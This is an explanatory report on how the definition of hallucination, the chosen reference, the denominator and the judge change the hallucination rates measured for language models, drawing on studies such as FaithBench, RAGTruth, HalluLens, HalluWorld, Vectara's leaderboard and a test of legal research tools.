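# How the Definition of Hallucination Changes Measured Hallucination Rates

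## What a hallucination rate is and which choices produce it

A hallucination is something a language model writes that reads well but is false, or that has no support in the document the model was working from. A hallucination rate is the share of a model's outputs that a test marks as hallucinated. It is usually published as a single percentage, which depends heavily on how the testers defined their terms.

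In the first stage of training, a language model learns from a very large body of text which strings of words are likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that this stage leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, show this most clearly. Nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, and for every right date there are 364 wrong ones that read just as well. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the paper's result implies that a model fresh from this stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

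A hallucination rate is the number of outputs marked as hallucinated divided by the number of outputs counted. The same replies can produce different rates, depending on how each number is chosen. Suppose a model is asked 200 questions, answers 150 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 40. The wrong answers are 5% of all questions, 6.25% of the questions it answered (10 of 160), and 20% of the questions it did not get right (10 of 50). If a stricter marker also counts 6 of the 150 correct answers as hallucinated because they include an invented detail, the rate over all questions rises from 5% to 8%.

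A prominent leaderboard uses the 20% version. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, divides incorrect answers by the sum of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 4% on that measure. This means that the model gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and either declined the rest or got them partly right. It doesn't mean that 4% of all its answers are false.

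### How the word came to cover so much

Outside computing, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in their *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that computer vision researchers borrowed the word in a favorable sense. A program "hallucinated" when it filled in detail missing from a blurry or damaged image, as its makers intended.

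In research on language, "hallucination" came to mean a fault. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied the word to translations "completely untethered from the source material". Under this narrow definition, a program that translates the word for "Thursday" as "Tuesday" has made a mistake but has not hallucinated, because the rest of the sentence still follows the original.

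Summarization researchers use a much broader definition. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the source document. One of their examples is a summary that mentions the "2016" London mayoral election, where the year is correct but does not appear in the article. Three annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, and a summary counted as hallucinated if all three flagged at least one word in common. BERTS2S, the best of the four systems tested, had a hallucination rate of 73.1%, or 65.3% if summaries whose additions were true are not counted as hallucinated. The journalists' own summaries had a rate of 76.9%. These were the articles' opening sentences, where journalists often put background that the rest of the article does not repeat.

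Then people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document. Those answers had no source to be checked against, so they were judged against facts about the world. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, which is roughly how a newspaper reader would understand it.

The later meanings did not replace the earlier ones. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions and found no consistent use of the term. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 agreed that researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, such as a reply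 of "I don't know". Four said they had done so in their own work. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also records a philosophical objection to the word itself, that a language model does not misperceive anything because it is indifferent to truth.

### The vocabulary

Researchers use two standards of correctness. *Faithfulness* is agreement with the source document the model received, and *factuality* is agreement with the facts of the world. A summary that accurately repeats an article's mistake is faithful but not factual. However, Ji and colleagues point out that some researchers treat the source document itself as the "fact", which makes the two standards the same.

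An *intrinsic hallucination* contradicts the source. Ji and colleagues give the example of a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article dates it to 2019. An *extrinsic hallucination* is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may well be true. Their example is a summary that says China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine when the article never mentions China.

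The meaning of "extrinsic" has since changed. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses it for content inconsistent with the training data or with reality, and Kalai and colleagues use it in nearly the same way. HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark, uses it only for content inconsistent with the training data. A true statement that goes beyond the source is therefore an extrinsic hallucination under Maynez's and Ji's definitions but not under Cossio's, and two tests can both report an "extrinsic hallucination rate" but measure different things.

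*Fabrication* is false or unsupported content that the model adds. *Omission* is the absence of something important that the output should have contained. *Misattribution* is citing a real source for something that is not in it. An *abstention* is a reply in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Kim and colleagues group abstentions with low-confidence answers such as "I am not sure but maybe", although these replies do contain an answer that may be wrong.

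A *claim* is one checkable statement taken from a longer answer. The *judge* decides whether an output is hallucinated, and can be a person, a classifier trained for the job, or another language model.

### The framework of Liu and colleagues

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) argues that all these usages share one five-part structure and differ only in how researchers fill in the parts.

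The *reference world model* is whatever the tester treats as the truth. Formally, it is a triple W = (S, H, R), where S is a set of possible states of the world, H is a set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and R is the set of rules for which states and histories are compatible. In practice, it can be a single article, a database, a snapshot of Wikipedia, or the rules of chess.

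The *view function*, V, picks out the part of that world the model can access for a given input. This may be the whole article, a few retrieved pages, or nothing.

The *conflict policy*, P, settles which source wins when two disagree.

The *set of claims*, C(y), contains the separate checkable statements in the model's output y.

The *truth function*, T, takes the input x and one claim c and returns one of three values: true, false or unknown.

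An output y is then a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y), even if all its other claims are true.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented news story. A company reports revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and its chief executive blames supply chains. The model's summary gives the revenue correctly but states that the company exceeded expectations and that the chief executive praised its performance. The article is the reference, the model receives all of it, and outside knowledge may not override it. One claim is true and two are false, so the summary is hallucinated.

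In another of their cases, a model with no documents to consult answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The winner was Jon Fosse. The answer counts as a hallucination even though the view is empty. The view still affects how many errors a model makes. Liu and colleagues explain the benefit of retrieval, where a program looks up documents and passes them to the model, as a change to V. The same model can therefore have a lower hallucination rate on the same questions if the testers let it look things up.

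Liu and colleagues open with an example in which the conflict policy determines whether a reply counts as a hallucination. A model receives a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London, and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. Liu and colleagues observe that a summarization researcher might call this a hallucination, while a researcher who works on open-ended question answering might not.

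Suppose the reference contains both the passage and ordinary facts about the world. The reply makes two claims, that Holmes is fictional and that he has no real address. The passage doesn't address whether he is fictional, so the first claim is judged against world knowledge and is true. The second claim contradicts the passage but matches world knowledge. If the policy gives precedence to the passage, the second claim is false and the reply is a hallucination, but if it gives precedence to world knowledge, both claims are true and the reply is correct. On a test of a hundred items like this one, a model that always replied this way would have a hallucination rate of 100% under the first policy and 0% under the second. A model that answered "221B Baker Street" every time would get the opposite scores, at least if the judge took the answer as a statement about the real London.

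Under the definition above, a claim with the value "unknown" does not make an output hallucinated. But Maynez and colleagues count any unsupported words against a summary, including claims that would come out as unknown, such as the added sentence about Chinese vaccine trials. The two positions are consistent only if the tester adds a rule that the source is complete, so that anything missing from it counts as false. Liu and colleagues adopt this rule for their news story by stipulating that the article is a complete description of events. Without this rule, most of the hallucinations Maynez and colleagues found would not be counted, since most were extrinsic.

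Liu and colleagues also exclude some failures, such as planning errors, from their definition of hallucination. In their example, a software agent is told to click "Submit" on a payment page where the only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent tries to click a Submit button, it has hallucinated, because the action implies a button that does not exist. If it understands the page correctly but picks a poor next step, it has made a planning error.

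### What the framework leaves open

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme still requires judgment. Testers have to decide how to split an answer into claims. The scheme mostly excludes hedged statements, because a claim like "X is likely" can't be tested the way "X is 70% likely" can. Open-ended questions have no complete reference, so testers have to use a bounded one with a stated date, and their policy for handling disagreements between sources may be subjective. To avoid these problems, Liu and colleagues prefer to test models in artificial worlds such as chess, where a program can check the claim that White can take Black's queen in one move against the board and the rules, without human opinion. Few of the questions people ask chatbots can be checked this way.

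Four further matters lie outside the definition altogether.

When a single false claim is enough to count a summary as a hallucination, the hallucination rate doesn't reflect the severity of errors. A summary that misspells a street name counts the same as one that multiplies a drug dose by ten.

The rate also doesn't count omissions, because C(y) contains only what the output expresses. A summary of the news story that gave only the $2.1 billion in revenue would have a perfect score, even though it leaves out what an investor would most want to know, that the company missed expectations.

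The framework classifies individual outputs, but it also doesn't specify the denominator for a hallucination rate. This matters most for abstentions. As Kalai and colleagues remark, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and the tester must decide whether to count its refusals in the denominator.

Finally, real judges make mistakes, unlike the truth function, which is correct by definition, so a published rate always includes the judge's errors as well as the model's. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, from the AI company Vectara, describes a leaderboard that has tracked hallucination rates since 2023 with a trained detector, HHEM. Because existing detection methods had limitations, Vectara built a second judge, FaithJudge, which uses a language model guided by human-annotated examples.

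The measured rate also depends on how the test is run. Kim and colleagues asked a model each question in 30 paraphrases, none of which added a hint, and also varied the instructions and sampling settings. Some wrong answers persisted through every variation, but others became correct when the question was reworded, so the result of a test that asks each question once depends partly on the wording its makers chose. If a model never answers a question correctly but expresses uncertainty under at least one variation, Kim and colleagues count the question as uncertainty, not hallucination. Under this rule, adding an instruction that invites the model to admit ignorance can remove a question from the hallucination count, even if the model's answer to the original wording was confident and wrong.

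Anyone who wants to produce a hallucination rate, or to read one, therefore has seven choices to look for.

| Choice | What the tester has to settle |
|---|---|
| Reference | Whether truth means a source document, the world or the training data, and which wins in a conflict |
| Errors that count | Contradictions only, or also unsupported, misattributed and trivial statements |
| Unit | A claim, a whole answer or a conversation |
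| Omissions | Whether leaving out something important is an error |
| Refusals | Whether a question the model declined stays on the bottom of the fraction |
| Judge | A person, a trained classifier or a language model, and how often that judge is wrong |
| Test conditions | Wording, instructions, access to documents, sampling settings and number of attempts |

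## Choosing the reference: a source document, the world or the training data

Testers decide whether a statement is a hallucination by checking it against a reference. They use three kinds: the source document the model received, facts about the world, and the model's training data. A statement can pass against one of these and fail against another.

When the reference is a source document, the judge decides whether the document supports the statement, regardless of whether the document is right. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a set of human-labeled summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odorless is a hallucination. This reference suits tasks where the reader wants to know what a document contains, such as summarizing a contract or answering questions from a company's manuals.

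If the reference is the world, the judge looks the statement up. This reference suits open questions, where there is no source document and the person asking may act on the answer. The tester has to choose an authority, such as an encyclopedia or a search engine, and a date, because the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes.

The training data is a less common reference. The judge must determine whether anything in it supports the statement. This is most useful to developers because it shows whether a model learned a false claim or made it up.

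### The same summaries under different rules

Suppose two models summarize the same 100 articles from a local newspaper, and each summary makes a single claim. One article correctly reports that the council will close a footbridge in May, but it says the bridge opened in 1974 instead of 1976.

Every claim falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the article supports it and whether it is true.

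| Cell | Example | Model A | Model B | Article as reference | World as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | The bridge will close in May | 80 | 80 | Passes | Passes |
| Supported but false | The bridge opened in 1974 | 6 | 14 | Passes | Hallucination |
| Unsupported but true | The bridge opened in 1976 | 10 | 2 | Hallucination | Passes |
| Unsupported and false | The bridge opened in 1985 | 4 | 4 | Hallucination | Hallucination |

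Checking the same summaries against the world instead of the articles reverses the models' ranking. Measured against the articles, Model A has a hallucination rate of 14% (10 + 4) and Model B has a rate of 6% (2 + 4). Measured against the world, Model A's rate is 10% (6 + 4) and Model B's is 18% (14 + 4).

All of the disagreement comes from the two middle rows. Model A often replaces the newspaper's mistakes with the right facts, which makes it the better choice for someone who wants to know about the bridge. Model B repeats the mistakes, so it suits someone who wants to know what the newspaper printed.

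A tester could also count only claims that are both unsupported and false, which would give both models a rate of 4%, or count every claim that is unsupported, false or both, which would give both 20%. So for the same summaries, either model can have the lower rate, or the two can tie, depending on the rule.

Two references can also give the same rate even when different claims count as hallucinations. A model with 8 claims in each middle row and 4 in the last would score 12% against either reference, but 16 of its 100 claims would count as hallucinations under only one of them.

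### How Vectara scores a summary

Vectara's leaderboard uses the source document as the reference. Each model gets the same collection of articles, which isn't public and has numbered more than 7,700 since Vectara changed the articles in 2025. They cover subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sports, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

The model receives the same prompt with every article. It must write a concise, factual summary from the passage alone, under the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." The summary must keep the article's tone and be no longer than 20% of the article's length. If the text is unreadable or doesn't contain enough to summarize, the model should reply with a fixed sentence declining the task.

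Vectara's detector, HHEM, then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, so a score of 0.49 counts the same as a score of 0.02.

Finally, Vectara divides the number of hallucinated summaries by the number of articles the model summarized. If a model declines 700 of 7,700 articles and 350 of its 7,000 summaries score below 0.5, its hallucination rate is 5%. A model could lower this rate by declining difficult articles, so Vectara separately publishes the share of articles summarized as the "answer rate", which is about 91% in this example.

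When the new articles came into use in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which is much better at reasoning, had a rate of 13.6%. Vectara says the leaderboard compares the "factuality" of models, but in this report's terms it measures faithfulness. The 13.6% therefore doesn't measure how often Gemini 3 Pro states falsehoods about the world, since some of the additions HHEM caught may have been true.

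The prompt does make the strict standard fairer, because Vectara has told the model not to use outside knowledge, so a true addition is at least a failure to follow instructions. But the ban on inference is stricter than some researchers' idea of faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues did not count anything as hallucinated if a reader could infer it from the article. Two testers who both use the article as their reference can still disagree about what counts as support.

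### How often unsupported statements are true

The gap between a faithfulness rate and a factuality rate depends partly on how often a model's additions to the source are true. They mostly weren't in a 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues, who identified summaries of BBC articles with unsupported content and asked annotators to check 1,869 of them using Wikipedia and Google Search. A summary counted as factual only if all three annotators agreed that it was.

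About 11% of the hallucinated summaries from BERTS2S, the best system, were true, compared with about 3% of those from PTGEN, an older kind of system that could copy words directly from the article.

Excluding extrinsic hallucinations that are true reverses the ranking of PTGEN and BERTS2S. With the true ones included, 63.3% of PTGEN's summaries and 64.1% of BERTS2S's contain extrinsic hallucinations. Without them, the rates fall to 61.1% for PTGEN and 57.5% for BERTS2S.

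The change is far larger for the journalists who wrote the original summaries. Maynez and colleagues presumed these summaries were factual, so they didn't have them fact-checked. If the summaries were factual, the journalists' rate falls from 76.9% to about zero when the reference is the world.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a larger collection of 17,790 responses from six language models. The models answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarized news, and described restaurants and nightlife businesses from Yelp data. Annotators marked each stretch of text that conflicted with the supplied material or had no basis in it. Unsupported text was much more common than conflicting text, and 43.1% of the responses contained at least one marked stretch.

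Niu and colleagues counted unsupported statements as hallucinations even if they might be true. Their examples include naming a local police officer whom the source doesn't name, and claiming without basis that a restaurant takes credit cards. They also labeled these statements "implicit_true", so that anyone with a more lenient standard can leave them out and recalculate the rate.

Niu and colleagues had to make a similar decision about missing data. Some fields in the Yelp records were empty, and some models treated an empty field as a "no". For example, they would describe a restaurant as having no outdoor seating when the record had no information about it. The record doesn't establish such a statement, though it may well be true. Niu and colleagues counted these statements as hallucinations, again with a separate label. The business descriptions had the highest hallucination rate of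 any task, at 68.6%, and mishandled data fields were a large part of the reason.

Bao and colleagues put the truth of an addition into the categories themselves. Their annotators, mostly specialists in hallucination detection, labeled suspect passages in summaries from ten models of 2024 or earlier:

- *Questionable* passages are ones that people could reasonably disagree about. In one example, a train that was 2 hours 45 minutes late becomes "almost 3 hours" late.
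- *Benign* passages clearly go beyond the source, but common sense, logic or world knowledge supports them, so a reader would accept or even welcome them. One example is a summary that says "Joe Biden" when the article says only "President Biden".
- *Unwanted* passages are the remaining hallucinations. They either contradict the source, or are unsupported and also not factual. "I ordered a pizza from downstairs" becomes "The pizza is yummy."

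FaithBench therefore uses "extrinsic" only for additions that fail the factual test.

Each model contributed 75 summaries, and each summary was given the label of its worst passage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 13 summaries with no problems, 16 whose worst problem was benign, 10 whose worst was questionable, and 36 with something unwanted. Its hallucination rate is 48% (36 of 75) if only unwanted problems count, 61% (46 of 75) if questionable ones count too, and 83% (62 of 75) if benign ones are also included. The table gives these rates for six of the ten models, with each model's rank among all ten in parentheses.

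| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1) | 53.3% (1) | 66.7% (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% (2) | 53.3% (1) | 61.3% (1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% (3) | 54.7% (3) | 68.0% (3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (3) | 61.3% (4) | 82.7% (7) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% (6) | 64.0% (5) | 69.3% (4) |
| Command-R | 68.0% (8) | 84.0% (10) | 92.0% (10) |

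Counting benign cases, where a summary adds material that annotators found acceptable, moves Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fourth place to seventh and Gemini 1.5 Flash from fifth to fourth. Sonnet added a lot of this material, while Gemini added little but had more summaries that contained something unwanted.

Across all ten models, 575 of the 750 summaries had some kind of hallucination, and in 74 of those (13%) the worst problem was benign. True additions were probably more common than that, because a summary with both a benign passage and something worse was counted only under the worse problem.

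These rates are much higher than the same models would get on ordinary articles, because Bao and colleagues chose summaries from Vectara's leaderboard that automatic detectors disagreed about. Most detectors did little better than chance on these summaries. The figures are good evidence that benign cases can change a ranking, but they don't reliably indicate how often these models hallucinate in normal use.

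### Whether a true addition should count

The main argument for strict faithfulness is that other people can check the result. Anyone with the article can compare it with the summary, and the article will be the same next year. To decide whether a claim added by the summary is true, a judge has to find a reliable source and choose the date as of which the claim should be judged.

Annotators also disagree more when they have to judge whether an addition is acceptable. Bao and colleagues measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Alpha was 0.749 for summaries that were either consistent or unwanted, and fell to 0.679 when they added the benign category. Both figures come from a second round, after annotators had discussed their differences. Agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as 0.

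Another argument for counting true additions as hallucinations is that a model's knowledge goes out of date. Niu and colleagues give this reason, and add that models often get detailed facts wrong. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without saying that he holds it, and a journalist who knows the background writes "President Obama". That addition was correct in 2015, but a model that had learned the habit from older articles would be wrong to make it for an article from 2018.

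An addition to a summary can mislead even when it is true, because readers normally assume that everything in a summary came from the document. If a model summarizes a patient's records and adds a drug that people with the same condition usually take, the patient may well be taking it, but the doctor still comes away with a false belief about what the records contain.

Strict faithfulness, however, penalizes things that good writers do. Marking a correct addition such as "Joe Biden" as an error has no obvious benefit. Maynez and colleagues point out that an engaging sports report draws on an understanding of the game, and that a good summary for a particular audience reflects what that audience knows. They argue that additions are acceptable if they improve the summary and are factually correct. Ji and colleagues likewise suggest that correct additions could improve summaries.

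A program can also game a strict standard. Maynez and colleagues note that a document always supports its own first sentence, so a program that only copied out first sentences would get a perfect faithfulness score. It would do so even if those sentences were false. They therefore recommend combining a faithfulness measure with one that compares the summary to a human-written summary.

Strict faithfulness seems right when people will rely on the output as a record of the document, as with a summary of medical notes or witness statements. In other cases, it's better to label true additions separately, as Niu and colleagues and Bao and colleagues both do, so that readers can calculate whichever rate fits their purpose. This requires someone to fact-check the additions, which a strict test doesn't.

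The choice of reference probably matters more now than it did in 2020. Nearly all additions were false then, so counting the few true ones changed a system's rate only modestly. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on FaithBench's difficult cases, excluding the benign summaries lowers the number counted as hallucinated by about a quarter.

### The training data as the reference

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should distinguish hallucination from factuality. Facts change over time and people dispute some of them, so a test of factuality needs an authority outside the model. They define hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the model's input, which can in principle be checked without deciding what is true.

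They also argue that the two problems need different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination but doesn't add to its knowledge. Letting it look things up can supply missing knowledge and correct outdated knowledge.

Under Bang and colleagues' definition, a false answer isn't a hallucination if it agrees with the model's training data. For example, a model whose training data ended in 2023 might say that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. This has been wrong since the Paris games of 2024, but it agrees with the training data. Similarly, a model that repeats a popular myth from its training data has made a factual error but hasn't hallucinated. Bang and colleagues therefore classify TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, as a test of factuality, although other researchers often use it to measure hallucination.

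This distinction helps a developer decide what to fix, but it is less useful to the person who asked the question, who gets a false answer either way.

Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Each time their short-answer test is run, a language model writes 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages, so that developers can't train their models on the questions in advance. Another model compares the answers with those pages. GPT-4o gave a wrong or unverifiable answer to 45% of the questions it attempted, and Llama 3.1 405B did so for 27% of those it attempted. But Llama declined more than half of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 4%.

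These figures don't quite measure hallucination as Bang and colleagues define it. Under their definition, a statement isn't a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Suppose a model repeats a wrong date for a battle from a history website in its training data. This isn't a hallucination under the definition, but the test counts it as one because Wikipedia has the right date.

The opposite error affects their test of longer answers, which splits each answer into claims and searches Wikipedia for support. Claims that the judge can't verify count as hallucinations, including true ones that the model may have learned from a textbook or newspaper. Annotators checked 500 claims by hand and could not verify 5% of them anywhere in Wikipedia. For another 15%, the automatic search missed evidence that a person could find, although the judge sometimes reached the right verdict anyway.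 The final verdicts matched the annotators' in 77% of cases.

In practice, these two tests measure agreement with a September 2023 copy of Wikipedia, which makes them close to ordinary factuality tests with a fixed date. A company that can search its own training data could apply the definition properly, but outsiders would have to trust its results.

A third test in HalluLens largely avoids the problem by asking about things that don't exist. Some have names made by recombining those of real species and medicines, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". Others are businesses, events and products that language models invented, and the researchers used a web search to check that they didn't exist. No training data should contain information about any of these things, so any description the model gives as fact must be made up. Mistral 7B accepted the invented item as real in 86% of cases,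 GPT-4o in 42% and Llama 3.1 405B in 7%.

### A simulator as the reference

Documents can be wrong, facts go out of date, and training data is usually secret. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, May 2026) avoids these problems by testing models in small artificial worlds, where a program keeps track of everything that is true. The benchmark applies the framework from the previous section. The simulator's state is the reference world, and the researchers control how much of it the model can see.

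There are three kinds of world. The first is a set of grid maps with rooms, doors, fires and floods, and 839 questions about them. The second is a chess world, where the program takes a position from a real puzzle and plays 14 random legal moves so that the model can't rely on remembered games. A question might be how many pieces would be undefended after a certain move, and a chess engine works out the answer. The third is a Linux computer. The model reads a long history of commands and their output, typically 30,000 to 60,000 characters, and answers questions about files and processes. Some of these questions can't be answered from the history, and the correct reply is that the answer can't be determined.

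The researchers can also introduce a conflict and decide in advance which source should win. On some maps, a notice board contradicts what the model has observed, and the rule is that the model's own observations take precedence. In one version of the chess test, the model sees the correct board together with a line of standard notation that has two pieces swapped. This conflict raised the hallucination rate of GPT-5.5 from 0.3% to 4.0%, and that of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, from 2.0% to 6.0%.

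The table shows overall hallucination rates for five models. The chess results come from the version without the misleading notation. The first three models could reason at length before answering.

| Model | Grid maps | Chess | Linux computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
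| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |

Even with one definition and a fully known truth, the ranking of models depends on which world they are tested in. Kimi K2.6 does better than GPT-4o on the grid maps and in chess, but much worse on the Linux computer.

Error rates also depend on the type of question. On the grid maps, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about things it could see directly, but on 25.3% of questions about cause and effect, such as which tiles would be passable after a flood had spread. On questions that tested whether it recognized the limits of its evidence, it was wrong 0.1% of the time with the maps and 23.1% of the time with the Linux computer. Extended reasoning did not always help. Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on cause-and-effect questions was 25.2% with extended reasoning and 20.1% without it.

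Some comparisons between models are less controlled than the worlds in which the models are tested. On the Linux computer, reasoning models could use up to 16,384 tokens per question and the others only 256, so Liu and colleagues treat the gap between the two groups as an upper bound on the real difference in ability. GPT-5.4 wrote the Linux questions from records of how the files had changed and rated whether each question had a clear answer, so the correct answers are less certain than in chess, where an engine applies the rules.

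A complete reference also broadens the meaning of "hallucination". HalluWorld counts a wrong tally of the undefended pieces on a chessboard as a hallucination because the answer is false in the reference world, although most people would call it a miscalculation if a person made the same mistake. The simulator can determine the correct answer to every question, so every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the same as the error rate.

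## Deciding which errors count: severity, misattribution and unverifiable statements

Even after choosing a reference, a tester has to decide which departures from it count as hallucinations. Suppose a law firm asks a research tool 100 questions, and a lawyer finds one fault each in 25 of the answers:

- 4 state the law falsely.
- 6 state it correctly but cite a real case that doesn't support the statement.
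- 5 include a claim that the lawyer can neither confirm nor refute.
- 3 include a wrong statement softened by "may" or "probably".
- 2 misread a document that the tool was right to retrieve.
- 5 misspell a name.

The hallucination rate is 4% if only the outright falsehoods count, 10% if the misattributed cases count too, and 25% if everything does.

### Real sources cited for things they do not say

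In 2023 and 2024, legal publishers began selling AI research tools that answer questions by retrieving documents from the publisher's own database. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext said its assistant "does not make up facts". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext and also owns Westlaw, said retrieval had reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's new tool "to nearly zero".

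*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these tools in the spring of 2024, along with GPT-4 without document retrieval. The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions in advance so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice materials. Seventy concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 had a false premise. One asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian who absorbs sunlight meant for someone's solar panels commits theft.

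Magesh and colleagues call an answer hallucinated if it is false or if it wrongly asserts that a source supports it. They illustrate this with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| Answer | Source cited | Label |
|---|---|---|
| It does | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| It does | *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Hallucinated |
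| It does | None | Incomplete |
| It does not | Any or none | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | None | Incomplete |

A correct answer without a citation is only incomplete, because it doesn't assert anything false.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Just over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | Just over 1 in 6 |

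Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw all hallucinated less than GPT-4. The first two have similar hallucination rates only because incomplete answers are counted in the denominator. Without incomplete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for errors.

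These figures are out of date, because LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the tests. Magesh and colleagues also noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during the study.

LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" claim could still be true under a narrower definition that counts only invented sources, because its citations do link to real documents. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that no court had overturned, but took from it the "undue burden" standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Under the narrower definition, this answer contains no hallucination. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could then answer every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, and still be "hallucination-free".

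Two Thomson Reuters executives used the word "hallucination" differently. One appeared to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations. The other defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false", which would exclude a mostly correct answer with one false sentence.

Magesh and colleagues report false answers and misattributed ones as a single category, so their percentages don't show what the rates would be without misattribution. Leaving it out would remove only correct answers with bad citations, because they didn't check citations in answers that were already false. Westlaw hallucinated in about 67 of 202 answers, or 33%. If 20 of those were correct but had bad citations, leaving out misattribution would lower the rate to 23%.

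Thomson Reuters turned down three requests to test AI-Assisted Research, so the first release of the results covered only Ask Practical Law AI. That tool draws on articles by the company's own lawyers and has no direct access to cases and statutes, which makes it a questionable substitute for a general research tool. But Magesh and colleagues point out that Thomson Reuters marketed the collection of articles for general legal research. After that release, the company provided access to AI-Assisted Research, which had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools.

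One could also object that the questions were unusually hard. Magesh and colleagues accept that their rates don't estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in daily work. But they were testing the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and a rate of one in six on realistic questions is enough to refute it.

The main reason to count misattribution is that readers use citations to decide what to trust. A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real one to find out that it doesn't support the claim. Lexis+ AI, for example, described a law against camping on state land and cited a Missouri decision without mentioning that the decision had struck down the law.

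Checking legal citations properly takes legal expertise, because a case may support the claim but come from the wrong state, or a later court may have overruled it. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that an authority cited for a legal claim must exist, apply in the relevant jurisdiction, be current, have the legal status the system gives it, and support the claim. A test that detects only invented cases covers only the first of these five conditions.

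Magesh and colleagues' standard is also stricter than faithfulness. If a tool retrieves an overruled case and summarizes it accurately, the summary is faithful to its source, but they would count the citation as misattributed. They concede that an overruled case might still help a lawyer begin research.

Other tests don't check cited sources. One is AA-Briefcase, a test of office work described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its judges mark each report against a list of criteria, but they receive only the report, not the files it cites. They are told to judge whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", so a precise reference to a page that doesn't contain the claimed figure would pass.

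### Statements nobody can verify

Sometimes a judge can't find evidence for or against a claim. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, and the judge confirms 80, refutes 8 and can't verify the other 12. The hallucination rate is 20% if unverifiable claims count as hallucinations, 8% if they count as correct, and 9.1% (8 of 88) if the tester leaves them out.

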